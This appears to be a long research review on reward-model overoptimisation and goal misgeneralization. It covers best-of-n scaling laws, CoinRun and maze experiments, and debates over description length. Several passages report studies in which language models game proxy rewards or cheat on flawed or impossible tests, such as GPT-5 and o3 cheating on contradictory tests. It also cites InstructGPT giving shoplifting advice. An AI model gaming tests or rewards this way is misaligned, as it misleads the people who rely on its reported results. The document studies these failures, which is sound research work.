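Stronger optimisation has a more consistent effect than a larger action set. The classic experiment involves *reward models*, neural networks that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers train language models to score well on them. A reward model is only a proxy for what people want, so too much optimisation can raise the score while making the answers worse, which researchers call *overoptimisation*.

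In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect using models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" score as the intended reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences and used them as proxies.

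The simplest way to optimise a proxy is *best-of-n sampling*: generate $n$ answers and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. This is a pure search, and $n$ is the amount of searching. Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by its *KL divergence*, which is how far the distribution of final answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n sampling, it is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

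If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the improvement in the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The second is for reinforcement learning. In both, $\alpha$ sets how much the answers improve at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly further optimisation undoes the improvement. Both numbers depend on the proxy. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$.

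Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25. These values are invented, but the rest of the table follows from the formulas.

| Answers sampled ($n$) | KL divergence | $d$ | Improvement in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

The first ten answers bring most of the benefit. Beyond about 147, more answers make the result worse, but it takes millions of answers to lose the whole improvement. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

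The pattern is less regular for individual questions. For "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer that a small proxy scored highest out of ten was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a much lower gold score. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold score was even higher than the sponge's.

Random errors in the proxy usually wouldn't make the gold score fall by themselves. Suppose the gold scores were normally distributed and the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Optimisation would partly select answers whose noise happened to be high, so the gold score would rise less than the proxy score, but it would never fall. Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because optimisation finds answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer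 answers may be better within the training data, and the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

Better proxies withstood more optimisation. Larger reward models had a lower $\beta$, and more training data also helped. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model.

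Reinforcement learning produces much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a given KL divergence doesn't indicate the same amount of optimisation in both methods. The experiment also used a neural network as the "human" judge, so it couldn't detect errors that people make when judging answers.

A newer result shows how the safe amount of optimisation depends on data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If developers have $M$ comparisons between answers, and a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given prompt, then the improvement $\Delta$ in true reward satisfies

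$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence. Increasing $K$ beyond the logarithm can't raise this ceiling, and it risks overoptimisation. With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 0.01$, that point comes at a KL divergence of 8.7, and the ceiling is 4.2 standard deviations. Ten times as much data moves the point only to 11 and the ceiling to 4.7.

The total number of possible answers doesn't appear in the formula, so a language model with a thousand times as many answers to choose from would have the same limit, as long as $p$ did not change. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with $K$ and $M$ on reward models with up to 4 billion parameters, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, and the results closely matched the prediction. They did not vary the number of possible answers, so the claim that it doesn't affect the limit rests on the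 theory.

Other experiments found the same rise and fall with different proxies. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the proxy was a model that marked medical answers against a list of criteria. A separate gold score peaked at 31.2 percent after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 percent. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a model to solve programming problems, using incomplete tests with three deliberate loopholes as the proxy. The model's pass rate on these tests rose to 86 percent, but its score on the complete tests peaked at 49 percent near step 100 and then fell to 12 percent.

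Not every flaw in a proxy does damage, however. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes training one model against several flawed checking programs while an exact checker scored the same answers. With one of the flawed checkers, the proxy score ended at 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. A checker with a different type of flaw did no harm. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards, but does not investigate which errors cause which outcomes.

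*Chasing the Tail* (2025) suggests a way to reconcile these results. It argues that overoptimisation depends on how accurate the proxy is for the highest-scoring answers, because optimisation selects those. A few mistakes about these answers could therefore do far more harm than many mistakes about mediocre ones.

### Do more capable language models cheat more?

In Pan and colleagues' experiments, more capable agents often gamed their rewards more. The evidence for language models conflicts. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more on the study's larger software tasks. Beigi and colleagues observed that larger models trained on proxy rewards began to reason explicitly about how to satisfy the proxy. A model can use this ability to cheat or to write answers that satisfy both the proxy and the task.

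Other experiments found no effect of model size. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, using a weak judge as the proxy. During training, the share of newly awarded credit that a panel of other judges rejected rose by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes. The larger models gave better answers overall, even though they exploited the proxy just as much.

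Some evidence also suggests that more capable models fail less often. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found less reward hacking in larger models that work with both images and text, though the lowest rate, with 32 billion parameters and an improved reward, was 11.9 percent. *SpecBench* (2026) found that weaker models show larger gaps between visible and hidden test scores. *EvilGenie* (2025) had mixed results. More capable Anthropic reasoning models cheated less, but o4-mini and GPT-5 cheated at a higher rate on ambiguous problems, of which there were only nine.

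One reason for the conflict may be that only some tests give the model an honest way to succeed. The tasks in *ImpossibleBench* can't be solved honestly, so a model that is better at programming can only get a higher score by cheating more successfully. On an ordinary task, the same skill might make cheating unnecessary. The two kinds of test could therefore rank the same models in opposite orders without either ranking being wrong.

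"Larger" can also refer to different parts of the system. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, sorts earlier findings on reward hacking into "worse with scale", "better" and "flat or mixed". But the "better" findings include results for larger reward models, which are better proxies, while the "worse" finding is about more capable agents, so they could both be true. Larger reward models aren't always better, though. When *HARVE* (2026) compared eight reward models on pairs of good and deceptive answers, one with 20 billion parameters did worse than several smaller ones on most types of deception. Those models came from different developers, unlike Gao and colleagues' matched series, so their training may matter more than their size.

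Training differences also complicate comparisons between language models. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and initial training, but R1-Zero's later training consisted mainly of reinforcement learning. On Thaman's benchmark, V3 cheated in 0.6 percent of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent, the highest rate of any model tested. Size can't explain this gap because the models are the same size, but reinforcement learning may not explain all of it because their later training differed entirely. Training can also reduce cheating. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more capable than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 but cheated less.

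For such reasons, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) declines to infer any general effect of scale from comparisons between different models. Even the wording of the instructions can matter more than the choice of model. On a set of short programming problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under loose instructions, and o3 also cheated more than 85 percent of the time. When Zhong and colleagues told the models to stop and point out any flawed test, the rate fell to 1 percent for GPT-5 but only to 33 percent for o3. A comparison using only the loose instructions would have missed most of this difference.

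## What happens when only the training levels change?

In CoinRun, researchers can change which goal an agent learns by moving the coin in some of its training levels. The agent's actions, the rules of the game, the episode length and the reward can all stay the same.

In a CoinRun level, the agent starts at the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles on its way to a single coin. In the original game, described in OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, the coin lies at the end of the level. A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on 100,000 different layouts without ever seeing a coin anywhere else.

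### Two percent of the levels

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged the enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents, each with random coin positions in a different share of the training levels. They separately counted capability failures, where an agent died or got stuck on its training levels, and goal misgeneralization, where it reached the end of a random-coin level but missed the coin.

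Goal misgeneralization fell by roughly two thirds when just 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and higher shares reduced it further. The two-thirds figure is an estimate from a graph, the only place the rates appear.

An agent can pick up the coin by accident, because the coin often lies on the way to the right-hand end. To estimate how often this happens, Langosco and colleagues made the coin invisible and measured how often agents still touched it. Agents that had trained only with the coin at the end missed it less often when it was visible, so they may have been slightly drawn to it.

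In *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023), a similar agent collected the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 random-coin levels. A crude policy that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right did only slightly worse, at 55.50 percent. The trained agent's advantage may come entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall forever while the coin lay in view behind it.

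Even "reach the right-hand end" only approximates what these agents learned. The learning algorithm, PPO, trains an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow. In Langosco and colleagues' agent, the critic gave its highest values to the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right, even though the critic gave the highest value to the spot just before the wall. The actor had apparently learned "move right" and the critic "get to the wall". Both were trained on the same levels, with the same reward, in the same run, so no measure of the environment could explain the difference.

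Shah and colleagues reproduced the failure with a different learning algorithm. Their agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level earned almost the same reward on random-coin levels whether or not the coin was visible. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level learned to collect coins in any position. Recordings on the companion page *coinrun videos* show both kinds of agent dodging monsters and obstacles, so they differed in their goals rather than in basic skill.

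This second fix changed more training levels than it may seem. The possible coin positions were a tenth of a level apart, so about two thirds of the levels had the coin somewhere other than the very end.

### How hard are these games to search?

BRIDGE, the dataset used earlier to test the effective horizon, includes levels from CoinRun, Maze and Heist, all of which Langosco and colleagues adapted. In Maze, a mouse looks for cheese. Heist is a maze with locks and keys, and they turned it into a game called Keys and Chests.

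| Level | States | Actions | Horizon | Bound on effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, three easy levels | 62,300 to 223,000 | 9 | 10 | 3.6 to 5.0 |
| CoinRun, hard level | 272,000 | 9 | 10 | 2.3 |
| Maze, three easy levels | 244 to 1,460 | 9 | 30 | 1.3 to 14.2 |
| Maze, hard level | 1,750 | 9 | 30 | 7.9 |
| Maze, exploration level | 37,200 | 9 | 100 | 40.3 |
| Heist, easy level | 82,800 | 9 | 10 | 6.3 |

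These figures describe single, shortened levels of the unmodified games, not the tasks in the misgeneralization experiments. The CoinRun levels last ten steps, for example, while an episode in Armstrong and colleagues' version can last 1,000. The table doesn't measure how hard it is to learn one policy for 100,000 levels.

The table shows how much search hardness varies within a single game. Two of the easy mazes have the same actions and horizon, but their bounds on the effective horizon are 1.3 and 14.2. With nine actions, their predicted learning times differ by a factor of about two trillion. In CoinRun, the bound for the hard level is lower than the bounds for the easy ones.

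As in the corridor, whether the right and wrong goals lead to different behavior depends on where the reward is across all the training levels, which a figure for a single level can't measure.

Moving the coin in 2 percent of CoinRun levels doesn't change the branching factor, the horizon or the worst-case bound, so these measures can't explain why misgeneralization fell. This doesn't prove the independence claim, though, because the experiment varied only the training data. Testing that claim would require varying these measures while holding the training data fixed.

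### What kind of variety helps?

The original CoinRun agents trained on levels that varied a lot, but the variety was in the layout. Langosco and colleagues argue that this kind of variety is a precondition for goal misgeneralization. Without it, agents tend to memorise sequences of moves, which stop working when anything changes.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent that trained in a gridworld where the goal and a patch of lava never moved. When the researchers moved them, the agent got stuck. The paper presents this as goal misgeneralization, but getting stuck looks more like a capability failure. Varying the layout during training can therefore turn a capability failure into an alignment failure, by giving the agent skills that work in new levels without teaching it which goal to use them for.

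In Langosco and colleagues' first Maze experiment, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When they put it elsewhere, the agent went to the corner anyway. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better on fully random mazes, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer perfectly predicted where the cheese was.

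If the coin moves only a little, an agent with the wrong goal can still earn almost as much reward as one with the right goal. In the nine-cell corridor, an agent that starts in cell 5 and always steps right will still collect a coin in cell 7, so moving the coin there gives it no reason to change. Moving the coin to cell 2 would give it one, because the agent would never reach that cell by stepping right.

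In Keys and Chests, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and opening one uses up a key. Langosco and colleagues trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. When they tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory at the top of the screen.

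Because keys were scarce throughout its training, the agent had learned to value them, even though they were only a means to the reward. The position of the reward is not the issue here.

Shah and colleagues did change the horizon, and short training episodes caused the failure. Their agent collects apples in a gridworld while monsters chase it, and can pick up shields that destroy them. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, so they learned to collect shields. In 200-step tests, they kept favouring shields after the monsters were gone, and collected fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes was enough to fix this.

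The longer episodes reduced goal misgeneralization, which is the opposite of what should have happened if a longer horizon in itself made it more likely. They helped because they included situations without monsters. Longer episodes that only added more monsters would presumably not have helped.

### Levels that separate two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues make this idea precise. Let $R$ be the true goal, which training rewards correctly, and let $\tilde{R}$ now be a wrong goal that the agent might learn instead. A level $\theta$ is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the wrong goal is also best for the true one:

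$$\arg\max_\pi V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_\pi V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

where $V$ is the average return in that level. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the wrong goal loses more than a chosen amount $C$ of the true return.

Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which tries to maximise the average return over all training levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, a share $\alpha$ of the training levels is distinguishing, and training accepts any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training can accept a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere. Such a policy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$.

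Suppose the coin is in cell 2 in 1 percent of the corridor's training episodes and in cell 9 in the rest. An agent that always steps right has an average return of 0.99. If training stops at any policy within 0.02 of the maximum, it may well stop at this one. But if the coin is always in cell 2 after training, the same agent gets a return of 0.

At $\alpha = 0$, even perfect optimization doesn't rule out misgeneralization. Friedl and colleagues prove that if two goals have the same optimal policies throughout training, a training method that accepts any capable, optimal agent may produce one that pursues the wrong goal in new situations. Like the theorem above, this result shows that misgeneralization is possible, not that it is likely.

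The condition $\alpha \le \varepsilon$ includes neither the number of actions nor the horizon, but search hardness could still affect whether it holds by raising $\varepsilon$. If a task is so hard that training ends far from the best policy, $\varepsilon$ is large, and ruling out the wrong goal may require a larger share of distinguishing levels. This would support the conditional claim, since the same increase in search hardness would have no such effect if the training levels already separated the goals clearly.

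Abdel Sadek and colleagues used three kinds of computer-generated maze to test how large the share has to be. They varied it from 1 in 100,000 levels to 1 in 10, tried none and all as well, and measured each agent's return on 256 distinguishing levels.

| Environment | Wrong goal | Distinguishing levels | Share needed with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the top left corner | The cheese is elsewhere | About 10% |
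| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the dish | The cheese is not on the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Collect too many keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels and competently pursued the wrong goal on levels that distinguished it from the intended one, so the failure was not simply a loss of skill. The 2 percent that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not always enough.

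The necessary share doesn't follow the complexity of the task, either. Keys and Chests has several stages but needed about the same share as Cheese in the Corner. The two cheese mazes are similar tasks, yet one needed about ten times the share of the other. Three environments are too few to establish a pattern, but here the choice of wrong goal seems to have mattered more than the complexity of the task. Training for much longer made the agents slightly more robust in Cheese on a Dish, as one would expect if better optimisation lowers $\varepsilon$.

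### Training on the worst levels

If distinguishing levels are rare, one solution is to find them and train on them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this with *regret*, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the agent's own:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner. In *minimax regret* training, an adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to reduce it:

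$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda G^R(\pi;\Lambda),$$

where $\Lambda$ is a distribution over levels. The adversary doesn't need to know what the wrong goal is. It also has no reason to choose an impossible level, because nobody could do better there and the regret is zero.

The second theorem guarantees that this works if the optimisation succeeds. The agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level, and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training brings worst-case regret within $\varepsilon$ of zero, the agent's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ under any distribution of levels, including the one it meets after training. This bound does not depend on the share of distinguishing levels in the original training set.

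Real methods only approximate this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested PLR, which keeps a collection of levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and returns to them, and ACCEL, which also makes random edits to those levels. In Cheese in the Corner, agents trained with any version of these methods learned the right goal when 1 percent of the levels were distinguishing, compared with about 10 percent for ordinary training. The best version, ACCEL given the exact highest possible return, was robust in all three environments even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

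That exact knowledge came from a program that solved each maze, and most real tasks have no such program. The more practical version estimated the best possible return in a level as the highest return the agent had achieved there. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. Chests are rare in the distinguishing levels, so the agent was unlikely to achieve a high return there by chance. The estimate was then too low, which hid the regret.

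Here search hardness does contribute to an alignment failure. The intended behaviour was hard to find in exactly the levels where training could have corrected the agent, so the method's estimate of regret didn't reflect how badly the agent was doing. With an exact solver, the same method worked in the same game. The size of the environment therefore contributed to the failure only through its effect on that estimate.

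The guarantee also covers only levels that the adversary can create. If the training set had no distinguishing levels, the practical methods had nothing to amplify unless edits could introduce some, in which case ACCEL could still prevent misgeneralization. But the designers of a real system may not know which changes to allow. Shah and colleagues point out that countless features stay fixed during training, such as the absence of a pandemic, and that anticipating which ones will matter is hard. The reward must also be correct in the unusual levels, where designers are perhaps most likely to have made a mistake.

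### Changing the object but not the maze

The closest match in search hardness comes from an experiment that changed only the goal's appearance. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) trained agents in 8-by-8 mazes with four actions and a 200-step limit. Each agent learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some then trained on a second object. A red cross and a black ring in the same cell require the same moves and earn the same reward, so every search measure that ignores what the agent sees is identical for both.

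Brown and Young trained 108 agents on different objects or sequences of objects. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object the agent reached first. Nothing in training had determined how the agents should choose, but their choices were fairly consistent. After scoring each object from some of an agent's choices, the researchers could predict which object the agent would prefer in about 90 percent of the other pairs.

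The preferences depended on training history. Agents trained on one object and then another often still valued features of the first, even if the second didn't share them. When the two objects shared a feature, agents valued it more and learned less about what was new in the second object.

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts these preferences from the sequence of training goals. It represents an agent's preferences with ten numbers, although the agent's neural network has 4.8 million parameters. The model predicted the preferences of agents with two training goals even when the researchers fitted it only to agents with one. A version that ignored the order of the goals did almost as well, so order seems to explain only a small part of the variation.

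This supports the training-data part of the conditional claim, because the history of goals predicted differences that search measures could not. But a preference between two new objects isn't necessarily an alignment failure, since the designers never said which one they wanted. Brown and Young also used one type of network, one algorithm and one random seed per agent, and did not vary how hard the mazes were.

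There is less evidence of this kind for language models. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression such as "x + y − 3". Every example had two unknown variables, and the computer asked for their values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when given "6 + 2", it responded, "What's 6?" It had apparently learned the goal of asking at least one question before answering. The failure appeared on the easiest expressions because they had no unknowns, so asking a question no longer helped to evaluate them.

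Shah and colleagues' other language-model example is less clearly goal misgeneralization. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Perhaps it had trained mostly on innocent questions, where an informative answer is also harmless. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers like this. In that case the failure came from a wrong reward, not goal misgeneralization. The two explanations are hard to tell apart without the training data.

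The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the agent with the moved coin to explain how general-purpose AI might learn the wrong goal. That experiment is clear because the researchers controlled every training level, which is much harder to do with the text that language models learn from.

### Did moving the coin make the task harder?

The CoinRun comparison may not be matched, because placing coins at random may well make the task harder to learn. An agent that has to collect coins anywhere must recognise a coin on the screen and sometimes turn back for it, while an agent that always goes right can ignore coins. In an early version of Langosco and colleagues' results, capability failures also became more common as the share of randomly placed coins rose.

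If so, the result fits even less well with the idea that harder tasks cause more misalignment, because the agents with the harder task misgeneralized less. But the objection also means that CoinRun can't rule out an effect of search hardness, since the much larger benefit of better training data could hide a small harmful effect of harder learning.

Individual levels may also become easier when the coin moves. In the corridor, random play finds a coin in cell 9 in 23 percent of episodes, but a coin in cell 6 in about 75 percent. CoinRun levels have obstacles, so some new positions could be harder to reach than the end, but many are closer to the start. When only 2 percent of levels have random coins, the other 98 percent are unchanged. An experimenter could test this by recording how many steps an agent needs to learn each mixture of levels to the same standard.

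The difference in difficulty between the two goals is a more plausible cause than the difficulty of the whole task. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn wrong goals that are easier than the intended one, either because they are simpler or provide more frequent feedback. Going right is probably easier to learn than finding a coin, just as covering dirt was easier than delivering it in Osei's gridworld. But going right was presumably still easier when 2 percent of the coins were in random places. The change was that always going right no longer earned the full reward.

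## Does description length predict which goal is learned?

"Go right" sounds simpler than "reach the coin". If learners favour simple goals, that would explain why the CoinRun agents learned the wrong one. But to test this explanation, we need a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on how a goal sounds in English.

The standard candidate is description length, or *Kolmogorov complexity*. For an object $x$ and a programming language $L$, $K_L(x)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program in $L$ that outputs $x$. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short loop can print it. For most strings of a million coin flips, no program that prints the string is much shorter than the string itself.

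### Why the language matters for short goals

The *invariance theorem* limits how much the choice of language matters. For any two general-purpose languages $A$ and $B$, there is a constant $c$ such that, for every object $x$,

$$|K_A(x) - K_B(x)| \le c.$$

To prove this, take the shortest program for $x$ in $B$ and put an interpreter for $B$, written in $A$, in front of it. The result is a program for $x$ in $A$, so $K_A(x)$ is at most $K_B(x)$ plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses LISP and Python as an example, and notes that the constant may be large but becomes irrelevant for long enough strings.

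Goals can have very short descriptions, though. In a 1965 remark quoted by Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004) in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?*, Kolmogorov said he expected complexities measured in different reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* would be almost unambiguous. But an uncertainty of hundreds of bits is too large for comparing two goals that each take about 20 bits to state. Romano, Sigman and Figueira (2013), in *LT^2C^2*, call this a fundamental problem for short sequences, because any given sequence has minimal complexity on some machine. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to build such a machine by copying an existing one and making a very short program stand for a long one.

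Two toy languages show how this affects the corridor. Each has eight words, so each word takes three bits. They share six words: "if", "then", "else", "my-cell", "coin-cell" and "less-than". The movement language adds "right" and "left", while the coin language adds "towards" and "away", which move the agent one step towards the coin or away from it.

| Rule | Movement language | Coin language |
|---|---|---|
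| Go right | right (3 bits) | if my-cell less-than coin-cell then towards else away (24 bits) |
| Reach the coin | if my-cell less-than coin-cell then right else left (24 bits) | towards (3 bits) |

The two rules swap places in order of length. Adding loops and memory would make both toy languages general-purpose, but a one-word program would still be the shortest possible, so the order in each language would stay the same. This is consistent with the invariance theorem because the 21-bit difference is a constant. A long program that used "towards" a thousand times could define the word once in the movement language and reuse it, so the difference would hardly matter.

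The coin language is less contrived than it may look. Its word "towards" hides the work of finding the coin, but an agent that has learned to track coins on the screen is in much the same position, because it has already done that work.

More data doesn't necessarily make the choice of language irrelevant. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, both rules fit every training episode equally well, however many there are. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) identifies a further problem for *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised prediction method that gives more weight to shorter programs and that no computer can run. Its defenders say that predictions based on different languages converge in the long run, and that computable approximations can stand in for the ideal method. They can't rely on both claims, because no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour.

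The language matters even more when the learner acts. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and favours those with short descriptions. They constructed a language that makes AIXI think it is very likely in an environment where any departure from a chosen policy leads to zero reward forever. AIXI then follows that policy as long as it expects some reward from doing so, and therefore doesn't find out that the punishment isn't real. For sequence prediction, by contrast, changing the language alters the bound on the number of errors only by a constant.

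### Which description, and of what?

Even with the language fixed, several things in a task have a description length. The environment has one, and so do the intended goal, each rival goal and each policy. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, compares the environment's length $K(\mu)$ with the length $\hbar(\mu)$ of the shortest policy that earns the highest possible reward. For episodes of $t$ steps,

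$$\hbar(\mu) \le K(\mu) + K(t) + c.$$

An environment with a short description always has an optimal policy with a short description, because a program can use the environment's description to simulate every policy and pick the best one. The instructions for doing this add only a few more bits.

There is no matching lower limit. Hernández-Orallo describes an environment that produces an incompressible stream of observations and rewards the agent for repeating each one. The environment and the best sequence of actions both have long descriptions, but the best policy has a short one because it only copies each observation.

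This measure also ignores running time, so Go has a short optimal policy, "search every possible game", although no computer could finish the search. Hernández-Orallo notes that the inequality can fail for measures that also count running time.

Training may not require an optimal policy. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) instead measures difficulty by the shortest *acceptable* policy, one that scores within a chosen tolerance. In the corridor, the result depends on the coin's position, the tolerance and the language.

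| Coin during training | Return that training accepts | Shortest accepted rule, movement language | Shortest accepted rule, coin language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always in cell 9 | 1 | Go right (3 bits) | Reach the coin (3 bits) |
| In cell 2 in 1% of episodes | At least 0.98 | Go right (3 bits) | Reach the coin (3 bits) |
| In cell 2 in 1% of episodes | 1 | Reach the coin (24 bits) | Reach the coin (3 bits) |

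In the movement language, the last row has the hardest task by this measure, but it is the only row where the shortest accepted rule is the intended one. The risk of misgeneralization depends on whether training accepts a rule shorter than the intended one, and that depends on both the language and the levels. A longer description of the successful policy therefore doesn't imply a greater risk.

### Do neural networks prefer simple goals?

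The hypothesis is that, among the goals that fit the training data equally well, a learner acquires goal $g$ with probability proportional to $2^{-K_L(g)}$. In the movement language, this makes "go right" about two million times as likely as "reach the coin", since $2^{21}$ is about 2.1 million. In the coin language, "reach the coin" is more likely by the same factor. The hypothesis therefore predicts nothing until someone specifies the language $L$.

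A learning algorithm must have an *inductive bias*, meaning assumptions that make it succeed in some circumstances and fail in others (Sterkenburg 2026, *Solomonoff induction*). The question is whether a neural network's bias resembles a preference for short descriptions.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) argues that description length does predict which goal is learned. The paper connects networks' preference for short descriptions to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 idea that a computer running random programs produces outputs with short descriptions more often. The blogger johnswentworth makes a similar argument about trained networks in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022). If a policy needs fewer of a network's parameters, the rest can vary freely, so more settings produce that policy and training is more likely to find one.

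Suppose a network has 20 switches. A rule that fixes five of them leaves $2^{15}$, or 32,768, possible networks, while a rule that fixes twelve leaves $2^8$, or 256, so a random search would find the first rule 128 times as often.

Ivan Vendrov objected in the comments that common training methods favour something other than short descriptions. *Weight decay*, for example, keeps the sum of the squared parameters small, but a small parameter such as 0.4817 can be harder to describe than a large one such as 1,000. Vendrov also argued that if most parameters were free to vary, developers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice they managed a factor of about two before performance dropped sharply. Lucius Bushnaq replied that favouring small parameters may be roughly equivalent to favouring short descriptions, and that even a factor of two implies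 a great deal of freedom.

Even if networks were generally biased toward simple functions, we still could not predict which of two short goals an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues allow for this, since they expect agents to learn goals whose features the network's inductive bias favours, as well as simpler goals. Unless someone measures that bias separately, it can be used to explain any result after the fact.

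### The yellow line and the yellow gem

Langosco and colleagues ran an experiment that put two simple features, color and shape, in competition. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Excluding cases where the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time ($n = 102$).

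Location couldn't explain the choice, because neither object had a fixed position. "Yellow" and "line" are each one word in English, but colour looks simpler in pixels, since a single pixel can be yellow while a line is a pattern of several. One possible explanation is that the agent preferred colour because it has the shorter description.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this more thoroughly. They first found a problem with the original experiment, which showed the agent a shrunken version of each maze. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking made the line invisible about half the time and the gem invisible about 20 percent of the time. Many of the agent's apparent choices may therefore have been between an object it could see and one it couldn't.

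They built a simpler version in which both objects were always visible. Every maze was five by five cells with no dead ends, and the objects were pure colours. This cut a training run from about 40 hours of GPU time to 40 minutes. In total, they trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them in over 10 million episodes.

In most conditions, the researchers trained 100 agents for the same goal, varying only the *random seed*, the number that determines a network's starting parameters and which training levels it gets. Each agent played the same 1,000 new levels for each pair of objects, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first and how long it took. Trained agents took about four steps on average to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent that moved at random. This comparison let them tell a different preference from a loss of skill.

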